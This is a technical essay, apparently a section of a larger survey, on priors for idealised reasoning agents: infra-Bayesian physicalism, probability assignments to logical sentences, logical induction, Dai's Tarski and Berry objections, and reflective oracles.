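*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, goes further by having the agent's hypotheses describe the world from no particular point of view. Physicists write their theories this way, but a predictor like AIXI also needs a bridge rule, which translates the quantities in the theory into what the agent will observe.

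In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives Filan an example of the trouble with bridge rules, in which somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera and all the pixels go black. For an agent that describes the world through its camera, "ordinary physics until all the pixels go black, and then a different fine-structure constant" takes only a little more code than ordinary physics. In a description of the whole universe, this law is bizarre and takes much more code, because it has to specify that one camera among everything else. Kosoy and Appel want a simplicity prior that gives such laws the very low probability a physicist would.

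A hypothesis in their theory is a joint belief about the physical state of the world and about what every program in some large set would output. The theory is "infra-Bayesian" in that each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst of them. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the physical world is running. The agent knows its own source code, looks for places where the world runs that code, and expects to observe the inputs the code receives there. The link between world and percepts therefore follows from the hypothesis and doesn't have to be added separately.

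For the world to run a program, roughly, the physical state has to depend on the program's output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and the agent does not know which. If a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 when the output is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0, the two distributions overlap by 0.3 (0.2 for "lit" and 0.1 for "unlit"). The bridge transform then allows a probability of at most 0.3 that the world isn't running the program. It never rules out that the world is running it, since a closer look at the physics might reveal the program somewhere else. The agent's uncertainty about the output is essential. If it were certain of the output, as with 2 + 2, then according to Kosoy the answer to whether the universe is running the calculation would always be yes.

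Goals in this theory concern computations. For a diamond-maximiser, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that defines diamonds. A world with diamonds in the vault and a world with glass there run different computations, so the agent can prefer the first even if no camera could distinguish them. Its goal also still applies if the agent changes its physical theory, because every hypothesis refers to the same set of programs. Kosoy says the theory solves ontology identification with the assertion that computations are the correct ontology. Someone who wanted diamonds might not accept this, since a sufficiently faithful simulation of a diamond may then count as much as a real one.

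Of the proposals in this section that build on universal priors, this one moves furthest beyond percepts, because the agent's beliefs and goals both concern the world. It is still far from finished, since Kosoy and Appel work only with finite sets and a finite number of steps and have not proved that their agents learn better than AIXI-like ones.

Kosoy thinks the strongest objection is that the theory requires the agent's preferences to be monotonic, which means that if the outputs of all programs stay fixed, a world that runs more of them can never be worse. For example, an agent that cares only about seeing a red room or a green room must rank seeing both at least as high as seeing one, and seeing neither as the worst outcome. Under the theory, no world can be worse than the destruction of the universe.

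Human preferences do not seem to work this way. In the earlier example of a black box that tortures a person and then destroys the evidence, a physicalist agent could believe the torture was happening but, all else equal, could not prefer the box to be empty. Kosoy and Appel consider whether people are imperfect physicalists, whether something in the formalism is wrong, and whether we should accept this odd conclusion. Kosoy later wrote that every solution she knows requires accepting something strange.

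## How can probabilities be assigned to the sentences of a logical language?

The commenter under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* suggested using a general logical language, in which people can state whatever they expect, to describe the world more directly than through computations. A sentence prior gives a probability to every sentence of such a language, including those about a camera, a ship or the prime numbers.

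### Rules for a sentence prior

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) starts from two rules. A sentence that is true by logic alone has probability one. If logic rules out φ and ψ both being true, the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that the probabilities of φ and "not φ" add up to one, that φ is never more probable than anything it implies, and that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. If we add axioms, such as those of arithmetic, the rules apply in the same way to everything the axioms prove.

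These rules let one language express both observation reports and claims about things nobody will observe. Suppose the colony ship's last message is due tomorrow. Let R be "the message reports that the engines are in good condition" and W be "the engines still work fifty years after contact ends". Only R will ever appear in the observation stream. The table shows two priors, P and Q, that obey the rules.

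| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| R and W | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| R and not W | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| W and not R | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Probability of R | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of W | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Probability of W given R | 0.70 | 0.10 |

P and Q give the same forecast of the message but differ about the engines. A prior over observations contains only the forecast, 0.90. In P, a good report raises the probability of W itself to 0.70, the figure the physicist gave earlier.

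People usually have only a few such probabilities in mind. Hutter's group asks how to extend them to all other sentences. One of its answers is to change a starting prior as little as possible, as measured by relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence). Suppose we start from P and then hear that the ship's transmitter is unreliable, which lowers the probability of R to 0.5. The smallest change keeps the probability of W at 0.7 given R and at 0.2 given "not R", so the probability of W becomes 0.45.

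A sentence prior assigns a probability directly to the claim that the ship persists, so it needs no map from a program's memory to that claim. But W is only a symbol in the logic. Hutter and colleagues read a sentence's probability as the degree of belief that it is true in the "intended interpretation". The problem of ontology identification therefore remains in another form, because someone has to supply enough axioms about ships and engines to determine that interpretation.

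### Gaifman's condition

The two rules say little about "for all". The logician Haim Gaifman proposed a further condition in 1964. Let t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on be all the names that the language can form for objects of some kind. Then

P(for all x, φ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(φ(t₁) and φ(t₂) and … and φ(tₙ)).

Without this condition, a prior could assign probability 1 to each named raven being black and still assign only 0.5 to "all ravens are black". That would be consistent, because there might be a white raven that no name refers to. Gaifman's condition excludes such objects. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), a paper on the limits of computable inductive logic, shows that the condition follows from the two basic rules if we consider only situations in which every object has a name.

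Suppose that a prior for arithmetic gives the usual axioms probability one and that the numerals are the only names for numbers. Under the condition, the prior must then give every true sentence probability one and every false sentence probability zero. Simple calculations such as 2 + 3 = 5 can be proved or disproved from the axioms, so the prior gives each of them the correct value. If every instance of a "for all" claim has probability one, so does every finite conjunction of instances, and by the condition so does the general claim. If some instance has probability zero, so does the general claim. Repeating this step extends the result to sentences with any number of quantifiers.

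The twin prime conjecture therefore gets probability one if it is true and zero if it is false, even if nobody ever finds a proof, so a mathematician who assigns it 0.9 violates the rules. No algorithm can approximate such a prior either, because in the limit it would have to separate all the true sentences of arithmetic from the false ones. The four constructions below differ in what they give up.

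### Short descriptions in set theory

In his post about the aliens' black boxes, Dai also described a possible repair. His measure favours objects with a short description in the formal language of set theory, whereas Solomonoff's prior favours objects that a short program can produce. Mathematicians can translate almost all of their work into the language of set theory. If the language has n symbols, each description of length l adds n^(−l) to the measure of the object it describes.

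With 16 symbols, a description of length 50 adds 16^(−50), or 2^(−200), to the measure of the list it describes. The endless list of correct answers to the halting problem has a finite description of this kind, although no program prints it. If 50 symbols were enough, the list would have a measure of at least 2^(−200), and evidence could then raise its probability. Every rival list differs from the correct one somewhere, so as the correct answers come in, the total measure of the rivals that still match them shrinks towards zero. The probability of the correct list therefore approaches one.

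The objects can also be whole universes. A universe in which the ship persists and one in which it vanishes have separate descriptions and measures, so we can get the probability of a sentence by adding up the measures of the universes where it is true. Theorems are an exception, since they hold in every universe.

The measure has this reach, but there is no method for calculating it. We can at least run a program to see what it prints, whereas finding out which object a set-theoretic description picks out may require settling questions that no algorithm can settle. Dai also found that the measure still excludes a conceivable universe, one containing a device that decides every statement of set theory, because such a universe has no finite description in that language.

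### Theories drawn at random

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) defines a prior over theories in first-order logic, where "for all" ranges over objects but not over their properties. The construction draws sentences at random, with short ones more likely, and adds each to a theory unless it contradicts what is already there. The process continues forever, so it eventually decides every sentence. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the finished theory contains it.

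For a toy version, take two stones in a vault, each either diamond or glass, and draw from only four sentences with equal chances: "both stones are diamonds", "stone 1 is a diamond", "stone 1 is glass" and "stone 2 is glass". If "both stones are diamonds" comes up first, the process later rejects both claims about glass. If "stone 1 is a diamond" comes up first, the process rejects "stone 1 is glass", and "both stones are diamonds" then has an even chance of coming up before "stone 2 is glass". Counting all the orders gives these probabilities:

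- Both stones are diamonds: 3/8
- Only stone 1 is a diamond: 1/4
- Both stones are glass: 3/8

At the start, stone 2 is a diamond with probability 3/8. If a jeweller tests stone 1 and finds a diamond, the probability for stone 2 rises to (3/8)/(5/8), or 0.6. Testing one stone gives evidence about the other because the process could draw a general sentence.

In the full prior, a consistent sentence might be drawn first, so its probability is at least the chance of drawing it. If that chance is 2^(−length), the prior meets a requirement that Jeremy Hahn lists in notes from a workshop on such priors. The requirement guarantees that every consistent claim about the ship starts with a probability above zero.

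Demski hoped that priors of this kind would help people study realistic reasoning, since they make the structure of inference more visible than Solomonoff's prior does. An algorithm can also approximate his prior. Demski (2009), in *prior over assertions*, explained why for an early version. At any moment we may have overlooked a contradiction in some theory, but we eventually and permanently classify all of the N shortest theories correctly. The longer theories can cause only a limited error, and the limit shrinks as N grows. As with M, nobody can tell when the estimate is close. Demski asked in 2009 whether this early version was equivalent to Solomonoff's prior.

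Demski's prior handles statistics badly. Suppose we learn that exactly 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10^100 have some property, and we pick one of them by a formula that has nothing to do with the property. Most people would give a probability of 0.9 that the number has the property, but Demski's prior gives about 0.5. This is probably because a short formula allows a short sentence about the number, so the random process may draw an axiom that settles the question directly. It is about as likely to draw "it has the property" as "it does not". Hahn finds that the prior of Hutter's group also fails this test.

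Demski's prior also violates Gaifman's condition. A random theory can contain "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in arithmetic" even though each particular number provably encodes no such proof. Such a theory is consistent only because it allows numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on.

### Confirming that all ravens are black

Hutter and colleagues keep Gaifman's condition. Their language is higher-order logic, which can also quantify over properties and functions. They describe it as a formal version of everyday informal mathematics. An interpretation specifies what every symbol refers to, which makes each sentence true or false. They use only "separating" interpretations, in which a "for all" claim is true whenever it is true of everything that has a name.

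To construct the prior, Hutter's group lists all the sentences that are true in at least one separating interpretation. For the i-th sentence, they choose a separating interpretation in which it is true and give that interpretation weight 1/(i(i+1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to one. The probability of any sentence is the total weight of the chosen interpretations in which it is true. Each listed sentence therefore has a positive probability, a property the group names after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot.

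Together, the two properties let evidence confirm a universal claim. "All ravens are black" implies that the first n ravens are black, so

P(all black | first n black) = P(all black) / P(first n black).

Under Gaifman's condition, the probability that the first n ravens are all black falls towards P(all black) as n grows. So if P(all black) is positive, the probability that all ravens are black, given that the first n are, approaches one. Suppose "all ravens are black" has probability 0.1, and that otherwise each raven is independently black with probability 1/2. After three black ravens, the probability that all are black is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/8), or about 0.47. After ten it is about 0.99.

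If the prior instead allowed for unnamed ravens, the denominator might fall only to 0.2, and then the probability of "all ravens are black" could never exceed one half. Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior can confirm every universal claim that is true in some separating interpretation exactly when it has both Gaifman's and Cournot's properties.

But the theorem requires evidence about every named object. "No ship ever vanishes" covers ships beyond the horizon that nobody will check. So, as with programs A and B, observations never change the ratio between the probability of this claim and that of "ships vanish only beyond the horizon".

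The prior's probability for a claim like W is also rather arbitrary. When the construction reaches the sentence R, it may use an interpretation in which the engines keep working or one in which they fail, and either satisfies the theorem. No algorithm can approximate the resulting prior. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2013 proof by Will Sawin and Demski that the same is true of every prior that satisfies Gaifman's condition, avoids dogmatic certainty and is at least weakly consistent.

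### A market in sentences

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses the 10^100th digit of π as an example. Most people would give each of the ten digits a probability of about one tenth. But the correct digit can be proved from the axioms of arithmetic, so a prior that obeys the basic rules gives it probability one and the others zero. The rules require the prior to reflect all the consequences of its axioms at once, while people work out those consequences slowly.

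Garrabrant and colleagues let the probabilities change from day to day. They assume a deductive process that publishes theorems over time. On day n, for example, it might publish everything that follows from Peano's axioms for arithmetic by a proof of at most n characters. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences each day, and these should be sensible long before the proofs appear.

To define "sensibly", they treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If a sentence has probability 0.3 today, anyone can buy or sell shares in it for 30 cents. A trader is a strategy that issues a set of orders every day, which can depend on all prices up to that day. A trader is efficient if its strategy for day n can be computed in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

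Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the theorem appears, each share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit. It risked only what it spent before the theorem appeared.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is provable. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost five dollars in total. At least one sentence is true, so the shares are worth at least ten dollars.

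In the general definition, a trader's holdings have a value in each "world". A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

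Such prices are possible because the definition also requires a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. Without this requirement, a trader could profit at any price from a sentence that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents, by buying it below 50 cents and selling it at 50 cents or above. If orders vary continuously, then between a price at which the trader buys and one at which it sells there is a price at which it does neither. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* combines more and more traders into one large trader and searches each day for prices at which this trader has nothing to gain. Unlike the other three constructions, this algorithm is a program that someone could run.

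Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. They also prove that the limiting prices, which they write P∞, obey the two basic rules. Theorems have a limit of one, and a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limit strictly between zero and one.

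These limit results are not enough by themselves, because an algorithm could give every theorem probability zero until it found a proof and still be right in the limit. But if a fast program can list a series of theorems, a logical inductor's price for the n-th theorem on day n approaches one, however long the proofs are. If no efficient method can predict certain far-off digits of π, its prices for "this digit is a 7" approach 0.1 for the digits it has not yet had time to calculate. It can also give the twin prime conjecture a probability of 0.9 on some day and revise that later.

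Logical induction gives up Gaifman's condition in return. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof of a contradiction in arithmetic has fewer than f(n) symbols" approaches one as n increases. But the limit of its probabilities for "arithmetic is consistent" is below one, because that sentence cannot be proved from the axioms.

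The guarantees also concern only the long run. A logical inductor would still be one if all its prices on day 23 were changed to zero. Logical induction is therefore a much better account of how beliefs about mathematics could improve than of what anyone should believe on a given day. The known algorithm is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it theoretically interesting but impractical.

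### The limit prices as a prior over observations

The authors of the universal prior dealt only with strings of bits, but a logical inductor can handle those too. Add new basic sentences b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, and leave them out of the axioms. Nothing then proves or refutes any of them. We can read bₙ as "the n-th observation is a 1" and code a string as one long sentence. For example, 01101 becomes

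not b₁, and b₂, and b₃, and not b₄, and b₅.

The price of this sentence in the limit is P∞(01101). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C greater than zero such that

P∞(x) > C · M(x) for every finite string x.

So P∞ dominates the universal prior M. On any stream, the log-loss of P∞ is at most log₂(1/C) bits more than that of M. P∞ is also a proper probability distribution, unlike M, which is a semimeasure because some of its probability is missing.

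They then prove that M does not dominate P∞. For every constant, P∞ assigns some string more than that constant times the probability M assigns it. So M's loss on a string can exceed that of P∞ by arbitrarily many bits.

The proof uses streams that encode complete theories. The n-th bit labels the n-th sentence of arithmetic true or false, and the labels need only be consistent with Peano's axioms and with each other. We can list these requirements one by one as sentences about the b's, and they are consistent. Another theorem in *Logical Induction* shows that P∞ assigns any consistent list of this kind, taken as a whole, a probability above zero. M cannot assign this list a positive probability. If it did, a machine fed with coin flips would have a positive chance of printing a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which a classical result of computability theory rules out.

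For the same reason, we cannot get a sentence prior simply by numbering the sentences, treating their truth values as a stream of bits, and updating M on the axioms. M's probability for the first n axioms shrinks to zero as n grows, so probabilities conditioned on those axioms may behave badly.

A prior over sentences contains a prior over observations, which we get by looking only at the sentences about the b's. In the limit, this prior over observations forecasts at least as well as M, up to a constant, so using the wider language need not make forecasts worse. But a prior over observations does not determine the probabilities of other sentences, since P and Q in the engine example agree on observations and disagree about W.

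The theorem does not determine which of P and Q is better. If the axioms do not mention W, its price in the limit lies strictly between zero and one, and another theorem gives bounds that are further from zero and one when W has a shorter description. Within those bounds, two logical inductors can give the engines very different chances. Someone could add axioms about engines or condition on the message, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that the conditional prices also form a logical inductor. But these prices still depend on how the original prices related R to W.

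### Demski's answer to the mixture argument

Yudkowsky's argument about computable reasoning seems to make assigning probabilities to sentences unnecessary. If a program assigns these probabilities, the mixture M already includes its forecasts of observations, so M predicts observations about as well as the program does.

The 2016 theorem does not refute this, because no program computes P∞. Suppose we run a logical inductor and use its prices on day n, conditional on the bits so far, to forecast the n-th bit. If these prices yield proper forecasts, M's total loss exceeds theirs by at most a fixed number of bits. The unlimited advantage over M is a property of the limit P∞, which no running inductor reaches.

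Demski had largely accepted the argument in Dai's 2009 thread. He wrote that a better prior could not strictly dominate Solomonoff's, since in practice we would have to use a computable approximation to it. This is true of the forecasts that a running program makes, but P∞ shows that it is false of the distribution the program approximates. Earlier in the thread, Demski had noted that other uncomputable distributions dominate M, and considered whether M might still be the best we can do because an algorithm can approximate it in the limit. That is not a reason to prefer M to P∞, since an algorithm can approximate P∞ in the limit as well.

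Demski added that any prior based on description length in a sufficiently powerful system of deduction is a Solomonoff prior. He hoped for one with "some additional desirable properties", such as the explicit recognition of a halting oracle, given enough evidence. Such a prior would still be a Solomonoff prior, much as P and Q are two extensions of the same forecast.

A sentence prior can meet part of this hope. Let H be the sentence "for every program, the aliens' box outputs 'stops' if and only if the program stops". Demski's 2012 prior gives H a positive probability, and successful tests raise it by eliminating theories in which the box would have failed. The tests do not eliminate the theory that the box is right about every program that anyone will ever ask about and wrong about some other program. The initial weight of such rivals therefore limits how far the probability of H can rise.

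Suppose the box answers that the search for an odd perfect number in the earlier example never stops, and that the probability of H is still 0.95 after this answer. A prior that obeys the basic rules must then assign a probability of at least 0.95 to the claim that no odd perfect number exists, whereas M assigns no probability to H or to that claim.

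## Does every fixed language leave out something people can expect?

A sentence prior can give a probability to H, the claim that the aliens' box is a halting oracle, because the language of arithmetic has a formula for "this program stops". But Dai argues that for any language, however rich, there is something that a person can expect and the prior rules out. His post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* gives two arguments, one using Tarski's theorem that truth is undefinable and the other using Berry's paradox about short descriptions.

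### A device that decides every sentence

Let L be a language that includes arithmetic, so that we can number its sentences and refer to them by number. Suppose L had a formula True(n) that held exactly when sentence number n is true. By a standard construction, L would then contain a sentence G equivalent to "not True(g)", where g is G's number. If G were true, True(g) would hold and G would be false. If G were false, True(g) would fail and G would be true. Both cases are contradictory, so L has no such formula.

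Now suppose the aliens sell a device that takes any sentence of L and outputs whether it is true. If L could describe the complete list of correct answers, we could define True(n) in L as "the n-th answer on that list is 'true'". Tarski's theorem rules this out, so the list has no description in L. Any prior that gives weight only to objects that L can describe therefore gives the list probability zero, as Dai had already found for his set-theoretic measure. A person, however, would give the aliens some small chance of being right.

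Adding a truth predicate for L produces a stronger language L′, in which the list has a short description. But the same argument applies to a device that decides every sentence of L′. Logicians call a series of languages built this way a Tarski hierarchy.

The theorem also restricts which priors can be defined. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* examines a framework that Gaifman and Snir proposed in 1982, in which every truth of arithmetic has probability one. Nobody can define such a prior in the language of arithmetic, because "has probability one" would then define arithmetical truth, which the theorem rules out. The paper describes a trade-off, which Gaifman credits to Putnam, between how much a language can express and how accessible a prior over it can be. If only the statements provable from the axioms must have probability one, some priors can be defined in arithmetic, but none of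 them is computable.

### What the zero applies to

The zero probability in Dai's argument applies to a single infinite list of answers. The commenter who had suggested a general logical language replied that his prior assigns plausibility to statements, and therefore to whole classes of structures. Even if no statement picks out a particular structure, some statements describe classes that contain it.

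For arithmetic, an even stronger reply is available. Add a word for the box to the language, as any discussion of the box requires anyway. We can then write one finite sentence C that imposes these conditions, where A and B are sentences that do not mention the box:

- The box gives the right answer for every equation between particular numbers.
- It outputs "true" for "not A" exactly when it outputs "false" for A.
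- It outputs "true" for "A and B" exactly when it outputs "true" for both A and B.
- It outputs "true" for "for all x, A(x)" exactly when it outputs "true" for A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on.

If C holds for the ordinary numbers, the box's answer to every sentence of arithmetic is correct, because the answers for simpler sentences determine the answers for more complex ones. C is consistent, so Demski's 2012 prior gives it a positive probability. This doesn't contradict Tarski's theorem, because C uses the word for the box, and the original language still has no formula that defines truth in arithmetic.

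The same method fails for set theory. There, a complete list of answers is itself an object, and the language includes "there is a list such that". A sentence that held only for the correct list would therefore define truth, which is impossible within the language, so no single sentence means "the box is always right". But "the box is right about sentence n" is a sentence for each n, and an algorithm can print them all. In the limit, a logical inductor gives positive probability to all of them being true together. It still gives zero to the particular list of answers that is correct, because it remains uncertain which sentences are true.

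### Whether the device is conceivable

Yudkowsky replied under Dai's post that the device may be inconceivable rather than improbable. Suppose the device is part of the universe it answers questions about. Someone could ask it, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If it answers "yes", it is wrong because it didn't answer "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong because it did. No consistent universe contains a device that is right about everything in that universe, so an agent that gives such a device probability zero makes no mistake.

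Dai answered that his device decides only the sentences of some second-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as objects. Describing a universe that contains the device requires a stronger language, so the device answers questions about something simpler than the universe it is in. This seems a good answer, because a box that decides all of arithmetic but can't be asked about itself leads to no contradiction.

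Yudkowsky then tried to describe Dai's device within set theory. He took "true" to mean true in every possible domain of objects, and suggested a device that outputs "true" for exactly those sentences that hold in every set. Dai found that the two devices would give different outputs for the sentence "ST is false", where ST stands for the axioms of second-order set theory. ST holds in the collection of all sets, so "ST is false" is not true in every domain, and Dai's device outputs "false". But if ST holds only in a collection too large to be a set, then "ST is false" holds in every set, and Yudkowsky's device outputs "true".

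Yudkowsky pointed out that some sets may be large enough to satisfy the axioms. His device would then output "false" too, so its output depends on how many sets there are in the model we start from. He wondered whether the device could be about the "largest relevant" model, and was not sure he believed in Dai's collection of all sets. Both men said the subject was beyond their expertise, and they did not settle it. But the exchange weakens Dai's claim about people, because someone who expects the device to be right about all domains has a definite expectation only if "all domains" has a definite meaning.

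Yudkowsky also observed that the difficulty isn't specific to Solomonoff's prior. If we can refer to a whole collection of languages, no language in it contains the truth predicate for all of them combined. Dai agreed that Tarski's result affects more than priors. He wanted either a method that gives every such device a nonzero probability or a principled reason for giving it zero, and thought nobody had either.

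The commenter who preferred statements to structures argued that if we seem to refer to a structure, either some language can describe it or we are really referring to a larger class. On this view, a structure that nobody can refer to needs no probability, and a language is rich enough once it covers everything a person's preferences are about. Dai asked why any familiar logical language should be that rich. The commenter thought the standard ones would do for a prototype and that its designers could extend them as needed. This reply may be adequate for one person at one time, but it gives up the idea of a single language fixed in advance.

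### Berry's object

"The smallest number that nobody can define in under twenty words" seems to define that number in under twenty words. Dai applies this paradox to priors. For any prior P, he picks a tiny number that is easy to name, 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a power tower of more than seven trillion 3s. He then defines x as the first object, in a fixed order, to which P gives a probability below this number. This description is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give x a much higher probability than P does.

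One reader replied that the description of x must include a description of P, which might be long. A longer description affects only how small the number has to be. If P takes 10,000 bits to describe and everything else takes 200, x has a weight of 2^(−10,200), which is still vastly greater than 1/3^^^3.

A better objection is that M gives weight only to descriptions that a program can use to produce the object. "The first string x with M(x) below 2^(−1000)" is not one of them, because M is uncomputable. But it is hard to see how this makes M's predictions worse. Suppose that the strings are ordered by length and the fair coin has a five-bit code. The 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits have a total probability of at most one. Some of them, such as the string of all 1s, have far more than 2^(−1000), so others must have less. Therefore x has at most 1,000 bits. If a device printed x, M's log-loss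 on the printout would be between 1,000 and 1,005 bits, at most five bits more than a fair-coin model's. In effect, M would treat x as noise, which is how one commenter on the *Open Problems* post recommends treating uncomputable sequences.

Another commenter asked why x should get any extra probability for having a short but uncomputable description. Dai answered that we cannot be sure that physics is computable, and that somebody might build a device that finds x and shows it to us. The argument works even if x gets very little probability. Someone who gave such a device one chance in 10^100 would be giving x far more than 1/3^^^3, even though they could not say in advance which string the device would display.

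### The proof with ordinary numbers

Demski doubted that description length alone should determine probability, and asked whether the paradox depended on that assumption. Dai responded with a version that uses only dominance. This version applies to every P whose probabilities over infinitely many objects sum to one. The objects could be finite strings, if each is treated as complete rather than as the beginning of a stream.

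We can prove it without power towers. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let x_n be the first object not yet chosen with

P(x_n) < 2^(−2^n).

Such an object always exists, because at most 2^(2^n) objects can have a probability of 2^(−2^n) or more. We can define a second prior P′ that gives x_n the probability 2^(−n) and all other objects zero. Its probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to one.

| n | P(x_n) is below | P′(x_n) | P′(x_n) is greater than P(x_n) by a factor of more than |
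|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/256 | 1/8 | 32 |
| 4 | 1/65,536 | 1/16 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 1/4,294,967,296 | 1/32 | 134,217,728 |

If P dominated P′, there would be a constant c greater than zero with P(x) ≥ c · P′(x) for every x. For the object x_n, this means that c · 2^(−n) < 2^(−2^n), or

c < 2^(n − 2^n).

The right-hand side tends to zero as n grows, so no positive constant is small enough for P to dominate P′. The average of P and P′ dominates both, so for any P there is a prior that dominates P but that P does not dominate.

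Dai places P′ at most one level above P in the Tarski hierarchy. If P is definable in a language L that includes arithmetic, so is P′, because the construction adds only comparisons of numbers and a search for the first object that passes a test. So no prior definable in L dominates all the priors definable in L. One level up, we can use the truth predicate for L to pick out every definition of a prior in L and mix these priors together. The mixture dominates them all, but by the same proof it does not dominate every prior on its own level.

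M looks like an exception, since it is lower semicomputable and dominates every other lower semicomputable distribution. The construction of P′ does not rule this out, because an approximation from below can never confirm that M(x) is under a threshold, so the P′ built from M is not in the same class. However, M's forecasts are uncomputable, and Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that an ordinary oracle does not solve this problem. With a stronger oracle we can compute the forecasts, but it also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and we again cannot compute the best predictor for the larger class.

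Demski first suspected that Berry's object was ill-defined because it referred to every level of the hierarchy at once. Dai replied that it is well-defined for any particular well-defined P, and that problems arise only if we try to talk about all well-defined priors together. Demski accepted this and expected that any real solution to the older paradoxes of truth would also apply to priors. He added that a good solution might still be subject to Dai's argument but explain why that is acceptable.

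### A language that contains its own probabilities

One usual way to avoid the liar paradox is to discuss truth only from a stronger language. Another is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complains that languages with such gaps cannot test which sentences are undefined. It presents an alternative by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, in which a language has no truth predicate but does have a symbol for its own probability function P. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, P obeys a reflection principle:

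if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So if φ has probability 0.7, the claim that its probability lies between 0.699 and 0.701 has probability one.

Suppose a sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 0.3". If P(G) were below 0.3, the principle would give that fact probability one, so G would have probability one. If P(G) were above 0.3, G would have probability zero. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be 0.3. The principle does not require P to give probability one to "P(G) is exactly 0.3". P gives probability 0.3 to "P(G) is less than 0.3" and probability 0.7 to "P(G) is at least 0.3", and it gives probability one to P(G) being within any positive distance of 0.3.

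Berry's object can be treated similarly. Suppose a sealed envelope contains a whole number. Let D be the claim that this number is the first k for which "the envelope contains k" has a probability below 1/10,000. We might want to give D a probability of 1/100 because its description is so short. If P assigned probability 1 to the correct value of k, D would have the same probability as "the envelope contains k", which is below 1/10,000. But if some numbers have a probability of exactly 1/10,000, P can assign intermediate probabilities to the claims that they fall below the threshold. Each of these numbers can contribute at most 1/10,000 to the probability of D, and the first number actually below the threshold contributes less than that, so D can have a probability of 1/100 only if at least 100 numbers are exactly at the threshold.

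This is a considerable gain, since the language can now express the description that caused the problem. But it does not affect the dominance proof, which does not depend on what P assigns to sentences about itself. The language still cannot define a device that decides all of its sentences, including those about P. The principle also does not allow exact knowledge of P's own values, and the proof that such a P exists uses a fixed-point theorem that gives no way to calculate P.

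### Oracles that toss a coin

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies a similar idea to programs. Its oracle takes a program, which may toss coins and consult the same oracle, and a fraction p. The oracle always answers yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 is above p, and always answers no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random.

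Suppose a program asks a reflective oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, and then does the opposite of the answer. If its probability of outputting 1 were above 0.5, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. So the probability must be 0.5. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that every reflective oracle must answer this query yes or no with equal probability. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle answers yes 70 per cent of the time.

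Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such oracles exist. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) explains that sharing an oracle ends the regress of agents reasoning about each other's reasoning. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe can therefore use one to model each other. An algorithm can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit.

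Kusum uses a reflective oracle to define a class of predictors that includes a mixture dominating every predictor in the class. Each predictor, including the mixture, is a program with access to the oracle. The mixture's forecasts are computable with the oracle, and its probabilities add up to one.

Putnam's argument would normally rule this out. Suppose a contrarian program asks the oracle which bit the mixture favours and outputs the other one. If the contrarian's code is k bits long, the mixture's expected log-loss exceeds the contrarian's by at most k bits. Each time the mixture favours either bit, its log-loss is more than one bit and the contrarian's is zero, so this happens fewer than k times on average. At all other steps the mixture's forecast is exactly one half, and the oracle answers the contrarian at random. By contrast, the opponent in Dai's game against M always knew which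 bit to choose.

The arrangement also improves prediction. A hypothesis in this class can follow a rule wherever the rule applies and copy the mixture's forecasts everywhere else. Kusum shows that if computing the rule takes k bits, the mixture's squared errors on the bits the rule determines add up to at most about 0.35 · (k + C), where C is a constant. The bound that Bauwens and Kuznetsov found for the ordinary prior grows exponentially with k.

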